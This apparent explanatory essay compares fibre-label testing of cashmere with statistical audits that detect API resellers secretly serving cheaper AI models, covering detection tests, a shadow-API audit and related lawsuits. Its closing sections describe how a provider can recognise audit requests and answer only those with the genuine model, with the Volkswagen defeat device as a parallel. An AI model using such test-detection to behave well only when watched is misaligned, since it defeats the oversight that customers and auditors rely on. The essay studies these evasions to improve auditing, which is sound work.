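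The test did much worse when the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model related to Astra. It flagged none of the services when Luna's share was 10 per cent, 4 per cent of them when it was 25 per cent, and 78 per cent when it was 50 per cent. Wu and colleagues point out that even these rates are optimistic, because they had picked the questions using the same substitutes' answers.

*KBF* reliably detects complete replacement, but it also needs a fairly large diverted share to detect partial replacement. With one round of questions, the smallest share it detected 95 per cent of the time was 34 per cent for Kimi-K2 sold as Claude Opus and 75 per cent for GLM-5 sold as Claude Sonnet. A second round lowered these figures to 23 and 55 per cent. Under the square law, doubling the number of questions should divide the smallest detectable share by √2, giving 24 and 53 per cent. The close match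 suggests that the test still relied mainly on averages.

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models by asking for random strings and counting the replies that were unusual for the declared model. With 80 queries, they detected substitution 11 per cent of the time when another model answered 5 per cent of requests, 30 per cent of the time when it answered 10 per cent, and 85 per cent of the time when it answered 30 per cent. These averages exclude about a fifth of the model pairs, whose replies were too similar for the method to tell apart.

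That version of the test compares the number of unusual replies with the number expected from an honest service, so it also follows the square law. A stricter version, in which the auditor accuses the provider after a single very unusual reply, came close to the 1/ε rate. But the auditor needs many authentic replies to establish that such a reply is rare enough. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 3,000 authentic replies are enough for an audit of at most 50 queries if the false-alarm rate must stay below 5 per cent.

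### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL*, which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, describes a test that an auditor can use to look for odd replies without knowing the provider's settings. The test's null hypothesis is H₀′, the version that allows any configuration in the set C. Statisticians call this a *composite null hypothesis* because several distributions satisfy it.

A composite null is a particular problem for batch tests. An honest change of temperature can shift the whole batch further than a 10 per cent dilution does, and a threshold high enough to excuse the temperature will then excuse the dilution as well. But a change of settings tends to affect all the replies together, whereas dilution adds a few that are odd on their own. The test uses this difference as follows:

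1. **Scoring.** The auditor runs the declared model's weights on each returned text. At position t, the *surprisal* sₜ is minus the log-probability of the token that appeared. Hₜ is the average surprisal the model would expect there, and σₜ² is its variance. The reply's score is z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), which for genuine replies should average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.
2. **Temperature alignment.** The auditor recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which their sum is closest to zero. If the provider runs the model hotter than the auditor assumed, this step removes most of the resulting surprise.
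3. **Counting.** The tail statistic, K, is the number of replies that still score above 3. The auditor simulates honest audits under each configuration in C and finds the count that 95 per cent of them do not exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold, and a service fails if its K is above it.

Suppose a reply has 30 tokens, and at each position the model chooses between one token with a 75 per cent probability and another with a 25 per cent probability. A genuine reply contains 7.5 of the less likely tokens on average. A reply with 15 of them scores about 3.2 and counts as odd.

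If genuine scores followed a bell curve exactly, fewer than one audit in four would find any score above 3 among 200 genuine replies. The thresholds in the trials were much higher, from 5 to 8 such scores. Honest settings other than temperature, such as penalties for repetition, still produce some odd replies after alignment, and the auditor has to tolerate them. If 5 per cent of requests are diverted, only about ten of 200 replies come from the substitute, so most of those ten may have to look odd before the service fails the audit.

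*API-TAIL* tested the method on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, using replies of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings and up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings. For the 26 hosts it classed as ordinary and honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. To measure detection, it mixed replies from real substitutes with genuine ones. The table gives the percentage of 200-request audits that detected the substitute.

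| Model sold | Substitute | Replies | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, independent host | Short | 9 | 33 | 73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, independent host | Long | 19 | 69 | 98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Long | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29 | 89 | 100 |
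| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 95 | 100 | 100 |

The test easily detected unrelated models and did well against most related ones. Across all 16 combinations of substitute and reply type, the median detection rate for a 10 per cent share was 99 per cent. These results are much better than one would expect from comparing averages over 200 requests.

The exception is the previous Qwen release served from the developer's own platform, which the test almost never detected in long replies. Doubling the requests to 400 did not help. In short replies with fixed settings, the test detected this version 42 per cent of the time at a 10 per cent share, slightly more often than it detected the independent host's version. The difference in long replies therefore probably comes from the two hosts' default settings. If few of a substitute's replies score above 3, the auditor has few to count even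 in a large audit.

*API-TAIL* also calibrated the rank-based test and the MMD test on the same set C. With 200 requests and short replies, neither ever detected a 10 per cent share. The MMD test had only two replies per prompt from each side here, but in a separate trial on Qwen with ten, it still missed shares of up to 25 per cent. TokenRhythm adapted both rival tests itself, and their developers had designed them for an auditor who knows the provider's settings. An independent team might find detection rates somewhat above zero, but there are good mathematical reasons to expect batch tests to do poorly on small shares.

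The low false-alarm rate holds only for settings similar to those in C. One Qwen host openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones. Some hosts of 4-bit Gemma passed with short replies but failed about a third of audits with long ones. A host may therefore fail an audit because of an unusual but disclosed configuration rather than a second model, so the auditor should read the host's documentation before accusing it.

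An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor. But like the rank-based test, it works only for models with published weights.

### Diversion by hour, customer or length

The figure of 59 queries assumes that the provider diverts each request independently and with the same probability. A real provider might divert requests only when its machines are busy, only for certain customers, or only when a request needs a lot of computation.

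Suppose a provider sends everything to the cheaper model for one 72-minute stretch each day, which is 5 per cent of the time. An auditor who sends 59 queries in one burst at a random moment has only about a 5 per cent chance of catching the substitute. If the auditor instead spreads them over the day, one every 24 minutes or so, at least two will reach the cheaper model, although two substituted replies may not be enough for a test that has to tolerate several odd ones.

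Zhang and colleagues simulated a service that diverted 30 per cent of its requests to a substitute model in runs of varying length. With 80 queries, they detected the substitution every time when requests were diverted independently, 97 per cent of the time when the runs averaged four requests, and 77 per cent of the time when they averaged 16. With runs of 16, 80 queries amount to only about five independent samples, and at a 30 per cent share, all five will miss the substitute about 17 per cent of the time.

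Clustering does not increase false alarms, because an honest provider diverts no requests. But it does make estimates of the diverted share look more precise than they are. In the simulation with the longest runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true share only 35 per cent of the time.

If the provider sends all requests from 5 per cent of its customers to the cheaper model, an auditor with one account has a 5 per cent chance of being among those customers, and more queries from that account will not raise that chance. The auditor would need 59 accounts, chosen as if at random from the provider's customers, to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one receives the cheaper model.

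A provider that diverts only long requests to a cheaper model can evade a test completely if the test uses short requests, such as those for a random string or a single fact. The declared model would answer all of them. The provider could still save a great deal, because if 5 per cent of requests are long and each uses 20 times as many tokens as a short one, the long requests account for just over half of all tokens. An auditor who counted only requests would call this a 5 per cent dilution, although customers would be paying full price for a cheaper model on about half of the tokens they bought.

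## Buying samples from the market and acting on the results

When a laboratory finds acrylic in a scarf, regulators and shoppers want to know about the scarves still on sale. To draw conclusions about those, an investigator needs some reason to believe that they resemble the tested one.

A factory often makes many scarves from the same lot of yarn and sews the same label on each, so if one is acrylic, the rest of the line probably is too. Testing a single scarf can therefore discredit the whole line, but it doesn't show how common false labels are elsewhere. To estimate that, an investigator has to test garments picked at random from everything on sale. The share that fails estimates the rate for the whole market, though it doesn't show which untested garments are mislabeled.

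### CCMI's test purchases

CCMI buys products on the market that are labeled cashmere, camel hair or fine wool. The order looks like any other to the seller. CCMI then cuts a specimen that shows no brand or origin, gives it a code number and sends it to an outside laboratory. Because the laboratory doesn't know whose garment it is testing, it can't favor a brand that is also its customer.

If the result matches the label, CCMI closes the case. If not, it tells the retailer that the product breaks the law and must be relabeled correctly or taken off sale. It may also refer the case to the national authorities or sue. CCMI's *Complaint* (2021), which opened a lawsuit against Amazon, says the association also checks the laboratories by periodically sending them fabrics of known content.

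CCMI's members make and sell cashmere, so they gain when a cheaper imitation disappears. This gives CCMI more reason to test its members' competitors than its members. The code numbers guard against bias in the laboratory but not in the choice of what to buy, so the findings are good evidence about the garments tested but poor evidence about the market as a whole. The members' commercial interest also lets CCMI go to court. In 1986 a US appeals court allowed it to sue on their behalf because their sales gave them a stake in cashmere's reputation.

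### The European campaign

To cover more of the market, officials in eight European Union countries bought 132 garments, 104 in shops and 28 online, and an accredited laboratory in Italy analysed the fibres. The European Commission's *EU testing highlights widespread inaccuracies in clothing fibre labelling* (2026) reports that 49 garments, or 37 per cent, had inaccurate labels. The testing company Intertek (2026) dates the announcement to 18 June and says this was the first such joint campaign devoted to fibre labels.

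A different 132 garments would have given a somewhat different percentage. The usual margin of error, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, works badly for small samples. For four failures out of five it gives 45 to 115 per cent, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p̂ for the share that failed, n for the number tested and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it runs between

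(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

EU Reporter's *Inaccurate clothing labels a systemic issue, EU testing finds* gives the failure rate for each type of garment. The number of failures and the intervals below follow from those rates.

| Garment | Tested | Failed | Published rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tops | 44 | 24 | 54% | 40–68% |
| Baby clothing | 36 | 9 | 25% | 14–41% |
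| Active wear | 15 | 2 | 13% | 4–38% |
| Night wear | 12 | 2 | 16% | 5–45% |
| Scarves | 5 | 4 | 80% | 38–96% |
| Other | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22–61% |
| All | 132 | 49 | 37% | 29–46% |

Scarves had the highest failure rate, but only five were tested, so their true rate could be lower than that of tops. The difference between online purchases (46 per cent) and shop purchases (36 per cent) could also be due to chance, since the interval for the 28 online purchases runs from 30 to 64 per cent.

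The 37 per cent failure rate is not a rate of cashmere fraud, because the garments were made of wool, cotton and various blends, and a label could fail for giving the wrong percentages or misnaming a fibre as well as for hiding a cheaper one. Blends of natural and artificial fibres failed most often, at 64 per cent. Garments labelled as a single natural fibre, which would include a pure cashmere sweater, failed 15 per cent of the time.

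The intervals also assume that officials chose the garments at random. If they favored garments that looked suspicious, the true rate for the market would be lower than the rate in their sample, and a bigger sample chosen the same way would not correct the error.

The campaign led to action against the garments that failed. Authorities stopped the sale of 18 products, told the makers of two to correct them, had two relabelled and required warnings on three. In early March 2026 they were still dealing with the other 24.

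### Random and targeted samples

Suppose that 5 per cent of the wool and cashmere garments in a region have false labels, and that inspectors can spot likely offenders well enough that any falsely labelled garment is five times as likely to be picked as a correctly labelled one. About 21 per cent of their sample will fail. This targeted sample is a better use of the laboratory's time than a random one if the aim is to remove falsely labelled garments from sale. But a newspaper that reported 21 per cent as the region's fraud rate would be overstating it by a factor of about four.

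CCMI's purchases from Amazon were even more narrowly targeted. In 2021, after two earlier rounds of tests, it bought 18 scarves from one group of products sold as "100% Cashmere" and "Made in Scotland", and every one was acrylic. If 15 per cent of such scarves had been genuine, the chance of picking 18 fakes at random would have been only about 5 per cent. CCMI could therefore be confident that at least 85 per cent of this group was fake, but it learned nothing about other cashmere on the site.

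Regional inspections in China cover a whole category of goods. Bureau Veritas' *Market Surveillance of Textile Products in Some Regions of China*, on inspections from October to December 2025, lists 30 batches of wool and cashmere products in Guangxi, five of which failed for fibre content. The failure rate is 17 per cent, with a confidence interval of 7 to 34 per cent if the batches were selected at random. If inspectors chose the batches in response to complaints, the rate applies only to goods that people complained about.

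None of the ten batches tested in Wuxi, Jiangsu, failed, but this doesn't show that Wuxi's sellers are more honest than Guangxi's. If one batch in six were false there too, ten random batches would all pass about 16 per cent of the time.

An earlier inspection across Jiangsu found that 43 of 350 batches of clothing and accessories were substandard, according to Sixth Tone's *Market Watchdog Warns of Substandard Scarves, Down Jackets*. One scarf labelled half wool and half cashmere contained polyester instead of cashmere. The overall failure rate of 12 per cent covers many fibres and faults.

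### The audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang et al.) describes the closest counterpart for AI models, an audit of shadow APIs by the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute. Like CCMI, the auditors bought the service as customers. They did not tell the resellers about the audit, because that could have changed what the resellers served.

There is no register of shadow APIs to sample from, so the auditors looked for them in published research code. They began with papers accepted by two large AI conferences in 2024, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had code that called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The auditors then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses, collected any new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until they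 found no more. In total, they identified 17 services, used in 187 papers.

The auditors tested three of the 17 services in depth, choosing ones that were popular, open to the public and offered all the models they wanted to check. The results did not influence the choice. But popular services may be better or worse than obscure ones, and services that researchers use may differ from those sold mainly to other customers, so the auditors do not extend their findings to the other 14.

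Each of the three services sold eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. The auditors tested them with LLMmap, the classifier that identifies a model from its answers to set questions, and 11 endpoints (46 per cent) matched a model other than the one sold. The services had five, four and two mismatches. The Wilson interval for the overall rate is 28 to 65 per cent, but it assumes 24 independent draws, and these endpoints came from only three businesses.

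The 11 failures were of very different kinds.

| Closest match | Endpoints | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B at two services; GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B; DeepSeek-Chat matched Gemma-2-9B |
| Same model family, without extended reasoning | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat at two services |
| Older version | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat matched DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
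| Newer or more expensive model | 4 | Gemini-2.0-flash matched Gemini-2.5-flash at two services; GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o; GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 |

The four matches with newer or more expensive models are hard to explain as fraud. One service charged 29 cents per million output tokens for Gemini-2.0-flash, but the classifier matched it to Gemini-2.5-flash, for which Google charged $2.50. At Google's list price, the service would have lost money on every answer, so either it had access for far less or the classifier was wrong.

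To measure the classifier's errors, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three honest and three not. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 per cent of the time, a rate that would produce less than one false alarm among 24 endpoints. But three honest endpoints cover few of the ways real services differ. LLMmap raised false alarms in most of the honest cases in *KBF*'s comparison, so some of the 11 failures may be false alarms.

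The GPT-5 result needs particular caution. The two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with 9 billion weights should do far worse than GPT-5 on these. The endpoints' answers were also much further from LLMmap's record of GLM-4-9B than official GPT-5 answers were from its record of GPT-5. They may have served a stronger model missing from LLMmap's list.

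### Accuracy losses

The auditors also ran standard benchmarks on the services. On AIME 2025, the most popular reseller scored 40 points below the official service for Gemini-2.5-pro and 39 points below it for DeepSeek-Reasoner. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84 per cent correctly through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. On a test of legal reasoning, the resellers scored 40 to 43 points below Google's service for the same model.

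Yet Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the right model but reduced or turned off its reasoning to save money. Similarly, a sweater knitted from real cashmere but with far too little yarn would pass a species test but wouldn't keep the buyer warm.

The three resellers' scores on the medical questions were almost identical, which suggests a common cause. They may have bought access from the same supplier, or their software may have shared a default setting. If they had each decided separately to cheat, their scores would have been less likely to fall by the same amount.

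Using these services could also lead researchers to false conclusions about safety. In one attempt to make Gemini-2.5-flash give harmful answers, the official model had a harmfulness score of 0.90, where higher is worse, and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Researchers who relied on a reseller would have concluded that the official model was harder to misuse than it was.

### Surveys of ordinary hosts

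Shadow APIs are the least accountable part of the market, but established companies have also been tested. In 2024, Gao and colleagues used their two-sample test on such companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 of 31 endpoints gave answers with a different distribution from that of Meta's published weights. The survey is out of date because the companies have since changed their software and models many times, but it showed that choosing a well-known host did not guarantee an unaltered model.

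Zhang, Zhang and Qin later found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers, but this may not mean that hosts have become less faithful. A pair differs if either provider departs from the original model. At the 2024 rate, when 35 per cent of endpoints departed from the original, about 58 per cent of pairs would contain at least one that did, assuming the departures were independent. The newer method may also detect smaller differences, and neither survey drew a random sample of hosts.

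In the CISPA audit, the two-sample test also gave mixed results, rejecting 40 of the 66 comparisons between a shadow API and the official service. But a rejection may come from a different model, a different setting or an added instruction.

### What a failed test proves about intent

A test can show that a label is false without showing who knew. When CCMI found acrylic in a scarf sold by a shop in Japan, the shop explained that it had bought the scarf from Amazon, and apologised. Someone probably put a cashmere label on acrylic deliberately, but it wasn't necessarily the shopkeeper.

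API resellers have suppliers too. One of the three services that the CISPA auditors tested drew on more than 54 upstream providers. It described some of what it sold as distilled, degraded or of undisclosed origin. The auditors chose eight endpoints that it described as coming from the official source, and two failed the fingerprint test. The reseller may have lied about those two or been deceived by its suppliers. For this reason, when Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch a "deceptive model claim", they don't assert that the operator meant to deceive.

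Some failures are better evidence of intent than others. A service that charges the official price for GPT-4o-mini but answers with a small free model gains from the substitution, while a mistake is more plausible if it supplies a more expensive model than the customer ordered. Continuing to sell the same product after seeing the test report is also evidence of intent, because the seller can no longer claim ignorance.

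Under the federal Lanham Act, a business that sues over false advertising does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. It must show, among other things, that the claim was false or misleading, mattered to buyers, and harmed the business or was likely to. A Massachusetts law on misleading advertisements, which CCMI also invoked, covers sellers who could have discovered the truth by reasonable investigation. A reseller that never checks its suppliers would find such a standard much harder to meet than one that punished only deliberate fraud.

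### The Amazon and Etsy lawsuits

CCMI's dispute with Amazon shows that a notice alone may achieve little. By CCMI's account, its representative bought two of the "Made in Scotland" scarves in February 2019, and the laboratory found that both were acrylic. CCMI wrote to Amazon on 25 March. Amazon replied the next day that it had updated its filters to stop the sales, and asked for up to five business days for the change to take effect.

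Early in 2020, CCMI found the scarves on the site again, bought another and got the same result. Amazon questioned CCMI's right to complain but indicated it would deal with the problem. After the 18 purchases of 2021, CCMI sued Amazon and the supplier, CS Accessories, on 18 November. It accused both of false advertising and also accused Amazon of breaking its 2019 promise.

The case ended within three weeks. CCMI's *Cashmere and Camel Hair Manufacturers Institute's False Advertising Lawsuit Resolved* (2021) reports that CS Accessories accepted a permanent ban on selling garments falsely labelled as cashmere. CCMI and Amazon resolved their part of the dispute without a trial, so the court never decided whether Amazon was liable.

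CCMI sued Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers, in December 2022 and dropped the case about five weeks later, when the two sides settled. CCMI renewed its complaints in autumn 2025. This time Etsy went to court first, asking a federal court in New York on 22 December to rule that it was not liable for its sellers' descriptions of cashmere.

Etsy's *Declaratory Judgment Complaint* (2025) relies mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what others post on them. Etsy argued that its sellers write the listings and keep the goods, so it never has a garment to inspect. It had over 100 million items on sale, and more than 17,000 of its sellers had offered cashmere products at the time of the first suit. Etsy said CCMI wanted it to remove any listing that used the word "cashmere" for a product containing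 other materials, which would include a scented candle sold as a "Cashmere Sweater Candle".

Etsy did act on individual test results. On 9 December CCMI sent it laboratory reports showing that three products contained no cashmere. Etsy removed those three listings and every other listing by the same sellers that mentioned cashmere. It removed the untested products on the assumption that a seller who mislabels one garment may have mislabelled others. This is less reliable than assuming that scarves from one production line are alike, and some of the removed garments may have been genuine.

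Morton reports in *Etsy Sues CCMI, Claims Section 230 Protection For Alleged False Advertising* that Etsy withdrew its case on 5 March 2026 without getting a ruling, with each side paying its own costs. Morton also describes a US government lawsuit against eBay over illegal chemicals and devices that people had sold on its site. A judge dismissed that case under Section 230, and the government gave up its appeal.

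### Marketplaces and API resellers

The operator of a shadow API has a weaker claim to this protection than Etsy does. It advertises the model under its own name, sets the price and sends the answers, so it is making the false claim itself. Its position resembles that of CS Accessories, even if a supplier misled it.

A router that lists other companies' services is a harder case. It may be repeating a host's description of a model, much as Etsy displays a seller's description of a scarf. But every answer passes through the router's computers, whereas Etsy never handles the garments. A router can also check a host much more cheaply than Etsy can check a scarf, because it doesn't have to buy and destroy anything, and a fingerprint test like the one in *KBF* costs less than a dollar per model. A router would therefore be less persuasive than Etsy if it argued that checking is impossible at its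 scale, though Section 230 might still protect the router.

The bigger obstacle with shadow APIs may be finding someone to sue. CS Accessories had registered trademarks and an address in New Jersey. But 15 of the 17 shadow APIs in the CISPA audit had operators who did not properly identify themselves, and most took payment into an individual's account. Four of the services had closed by the time the audit appeared, though the auditors had no evidence that their work was the cause. They published the services' names only in masked form.

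AI developers might have grounds for suits like CCMI's, because a bad imitation sold as GPT-5 can take OpenAI's customers and harm its reputation. Developers can also act without going to court. OpenAI, for example, warns that it may suspend accounts that resell its service in countries it does not support. This works only against resellers who use OpenAI's models, because a reseller that answers everything with a free model has no OpenAI account to suspend.

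### Paying for the second-best service

A customer who can't sue may still be able to make cheating unprofitable. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a payment scheme based on game theory, in which the customer rewards providers for useful answers without trying to identify the model.

In their setting, a customer has T requests to place with K providers, each with a public price per token. A provider can secretly use a cheaper model, or add tokens to the bill that the model never needed. The customer gives every answer a score for its value, and the benefit from a request is that value minus the price paid. The customer announces the rules in advance:

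1. **Exploration.** Every provider gets B requests, and the customer calculates the average benefit from each.
2. **Exploitation.** The best provider learns the runner-up's average and receives most of the remaining requests. It keeps them as long as its own average stays at about the runner-up's level or higher, with a small allowance for bad luck.
3. **First reward.** The best provider gets B more requests if it met that standard, and each of the others gets B as well. The customer pays without checking the answers.
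4. **Second reward.** Each provider gets a further batch of unchecked requests. The better it did during exploration, the bigger the batch.

In the last two stages, a provider can use the cheapest model and bill for the longest possible text, so the customer expects worthless answers. These stages are a bonus for earlier good behaviour. Under the formula for the second reward, a provider that pads its bills by one dollar during exploration loses two dollars of unchecked payments later. Using a cheaper model during exploration is also unprofitable, provided that each extra dollar spent on a better model adds at least a dollar to the value of the answers.

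Suppose that, if providers were honest, a request to the best one would benefit the customer by 10 cents, and requests to the next two by 7 and 4 cents. Under the scheme the customer gets about 7 cents. The best provider only has to match the runner-up, so it keeps roughly the other 3 cents by using a cheaper model or padding the bill. This is similar to an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

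Cao and colleagues prove that the customer can't reliably do better. No scheme can guarantee the customer even a fixed fraction of the gap between 7 and 10 cents if it also gives every provider a strategy that is nearly optimal whatever the other providers do. Their own scheme falls short of the second-best total by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of requests, T, so the shortfall per request shrinks towards zero as T rises.

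They also ran simulations with recorded answers from real models to a type of math problem about flow through a network. Three providers each had three models and six possible strategies, from complete honesty to using the worst model and billing the maximum. With a million requests, B came to about 4,000. Across all combinations of strategies, the provider with the best model earned most on average with the strategy the theory recommends, which is honest exploration, second-best service afterwards and no effort in the reward stages.

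The scheme needs a customer that can place a very large number of requests and score the answers. Scoring is easy for a mathematical problem with a known solution but much harder for legal advice. The providers must also know how well their models will do, and they must not collude. If they did collude, the best provider could pay the runner-up to perform badly during exploration, which would lower the standard the best provider had to meet. Cao and colleagues think the most likely users are large business customers and platforms that combine several providers.

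Even when the scheme works, the winner can substitute a cheaper model as long as the answers remain good enough, so the scheme would not help a scientist who needs to know which model produced a result.

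## Tests the seller can see coming

A scientist who needs to know which model produced a result has to test for it, and most tests assume that the provider handles a test request like any other. The argument against relying on them has four premises:

1. A factory finishes a garment before its seller can learn that the buyer is a tester.
2. An API produces its answer after the provider has seen the request.
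3. The provider can tell test requests from ordinary ones.
4. The provider can answer the tests with the declared model and still profit by using a cheaper one for everything else.

If all four hold, an API provider can pass every test and still cheat, while a seller of false cashmere cannot.

### How well the premises hold

The fibres in a sweater are fixed long before anyone buys it, but an online seller still chooses which sweater to post. A dishonest seller could keep some genuine cashmere for customers it suspected of testing. It would have to guess which customers those were, since CCMI's orders look like anyone else's, and it could not swap the sweater after posting it. A shop has even less control, because customers take garments off the shelf themselves.

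An API provider has much more information to use. It sees the text, settings, account and time of a request before any model answers, and *KBF* assumes that a dishonest reseller may use any of these to choose the model. Choosing a model for each request is also routine, as OpenAI's disclosed router in ChatGPT showed. Some providers may also do this secretly. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused the two Chinese developers of diverting customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and passing off the answers as their own. This is a competitor's allegation, but the arrangement would not be technically difficult.

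The argument depends most on whether the provider can pick out the tests. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a method for checking companies that host open-weight models, write the cheating strategy as a rule. Let h(x) be 1 if the provider takes the prompt x for a test, and 0 if it does not. The customer then receives answers from

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) if h(x) = 1, and R(y | x) if h(x) = 0,

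where P is again the declared model's distribution and R the cheaper model's. If the auditor uses a published list of questions, the provider can recognise all of them. A secret list helps only until it leaks or the provider works it out from repeated audits. New questions prevent the provider from preparing answers in advance, but it can still notice that they are the kind of thing auditors ask.

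The provider doesn't need to recognise tests perfectly. Suppose it spots a proportion r of test requests and mistakes a proportion f of ordinary requests for tests. Customers get the cheaper model for a share 1 − f of their requests, while the auditor gets it for only 1 − r. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.2, customers get the cheaper model 80 per cent of the time, but the auditor sees only a 10 per cent dilution. Under the square law for batch tests, the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers to detect this as to detect a complete replacement.

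A provider has reason to be overcautious, because a false alarm loses it only the saving on one request, whereas a missed test may expose it. But if test requests are so similar to ordinary ones that r equals f, the auditor receives the cheaper model as often as customers do. Even knowing that an audit is under way doesn't help the provider if it can't tell the auditor's requests from the rest.

Answering the tests honestly also costs money. A reseller can buy single answers from the developer's official API, so it pays only for the requests it suspects are tests. A company that hosts the model itself has to keep both versions running. For a model with 70 billion weights and its 4-bit copy, a small host would need three graphics processors, one more than it would need to serve only the declared model. The added cost would be negligible for a host with hundreds of processors.

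The conclusion is therefore too strong. No provider can be sure of recognising every test, including those that nobody has invented yet. But when a service passes a test that is easy to recognise, customers learn little about how it treats them.

### Samples the seller chooses

A seller that chooses the sample can cheat without having to recognise a test. A mill could send good cloth to a laboratory, obtain a certificate and ship something cheaper. CCMI's *How Retailers Can Protect Themselves* advises retailers to ask for tests of each yarn delivery and each production run of fabric, with reports that name the retailer and the season. This makes it harder for a mill to show every customer the same old certificate. The mill may still have picked the sample, so CCMI also tells retailers to run their own tests, including tests of random samples of every colour and product code after delivery.

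LMArena, a public ranking of language models, had this problem in April 2025. Visitors to the website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine the ranking. Meta entered a version of its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place. Meta released a different version for download.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, added the downloadable version to its site and changed its rules. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The published comparisons showed that the customized version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The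 downloadable version did much worse, ranking below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls that reply evasive but notes in Meta's favour that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had entered the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". However, readers were not told that the result did not apply to the model they could download.

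The name makes it harder to argue that Meta meant to deceive anyone, but the ranking was still a poor guide to the released model. Meta didn't need to detect a test, because every voter received the version Meta had supplied. As with the mill's cloth, the remedy is to test what customers receive. This was easy for Maverick because Meta had published the weights. To check a closed model this way, LMArena would have to buy access as an ordinary customer.

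### Products that detect the test

Anonymous buying does not help if the product behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the pollution controls when the car was on the road. A laboratory could have bought one of these cars from any dealer and still got the wrong result. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring cars' exhaust on the road with onboard instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

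Cai and colleagues describe a similar strategy for APIs, which they call benchmark evasion. The provider identifies requests that are probably tests, answers them with the declared model and uses a cheaper one for the rest. This defeats any method that relies on known questions, such as a standard exam. A provider that already mixes two models could also send fewer requests to the cheaper one whenever it suspected an audit. Checking log-probabilities doesn't help, because the provider could return genuine ones for the suspected tests.

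Cai and colleagues present this as a scenario and do not report catching a provider doing it. The CISPA audit of shadow APIs suggests that some sellers don't try to evade tests. It used LLMmap, whose questions are public, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed. Even if some of those failures were false alarms, resellers that recognised the questions and sent them to the official model should have failed less often. But a provider that evades tests successfully looks honest, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody does it.

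In the first version of their paper, Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method both works for every model and withstands a determined provider. They saw more promise in attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of which weights it has loaded. Their conclusion is right about a provider that recognises every test, so auditors who rely on software try to make their tests hard to recognise or make recognising them useless.

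### Requests that look ordinary

Some tests are much easier to spot than others.

| Test | What the provider receives | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test of Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 requests per test, and ten tests per verdict | The same prompts arrive many times |
| First part of the test by Wu and colleagues | 12 short texts, 50 times each | Identical requests for a single token |
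| Random-choice fingerprint of Zhang and colleagues | Requests for random numbers or strings | Few customers want these |
| *KBF*, original form | Batches of ten factual questions | A fixed instruction and format |
| Rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues | 100 different prompts from real chats, once each | The prompts come from a public collection |

The requests that reveal most about a model are often the strangest. *SLICE* (2026), which presents a general statistical method and applies it to diluted services, took two random-choice prompts from Zhang and colleagues and collected 28,000 replies to each from two models. Each model's most frequent reply was one the other almost never gave, so a single reply was strong evidence of which model had answered. Such prompts are very efficient unless the provider is looking for them. Hardly anyone except testers sends them, so a provider that looks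 can spot them easily.

Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based test to avoid a recognisable pattern. Its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and the auditor sends each prompt only once. The trade-off is that the auditor needs the model's weights and a lot of local computing.

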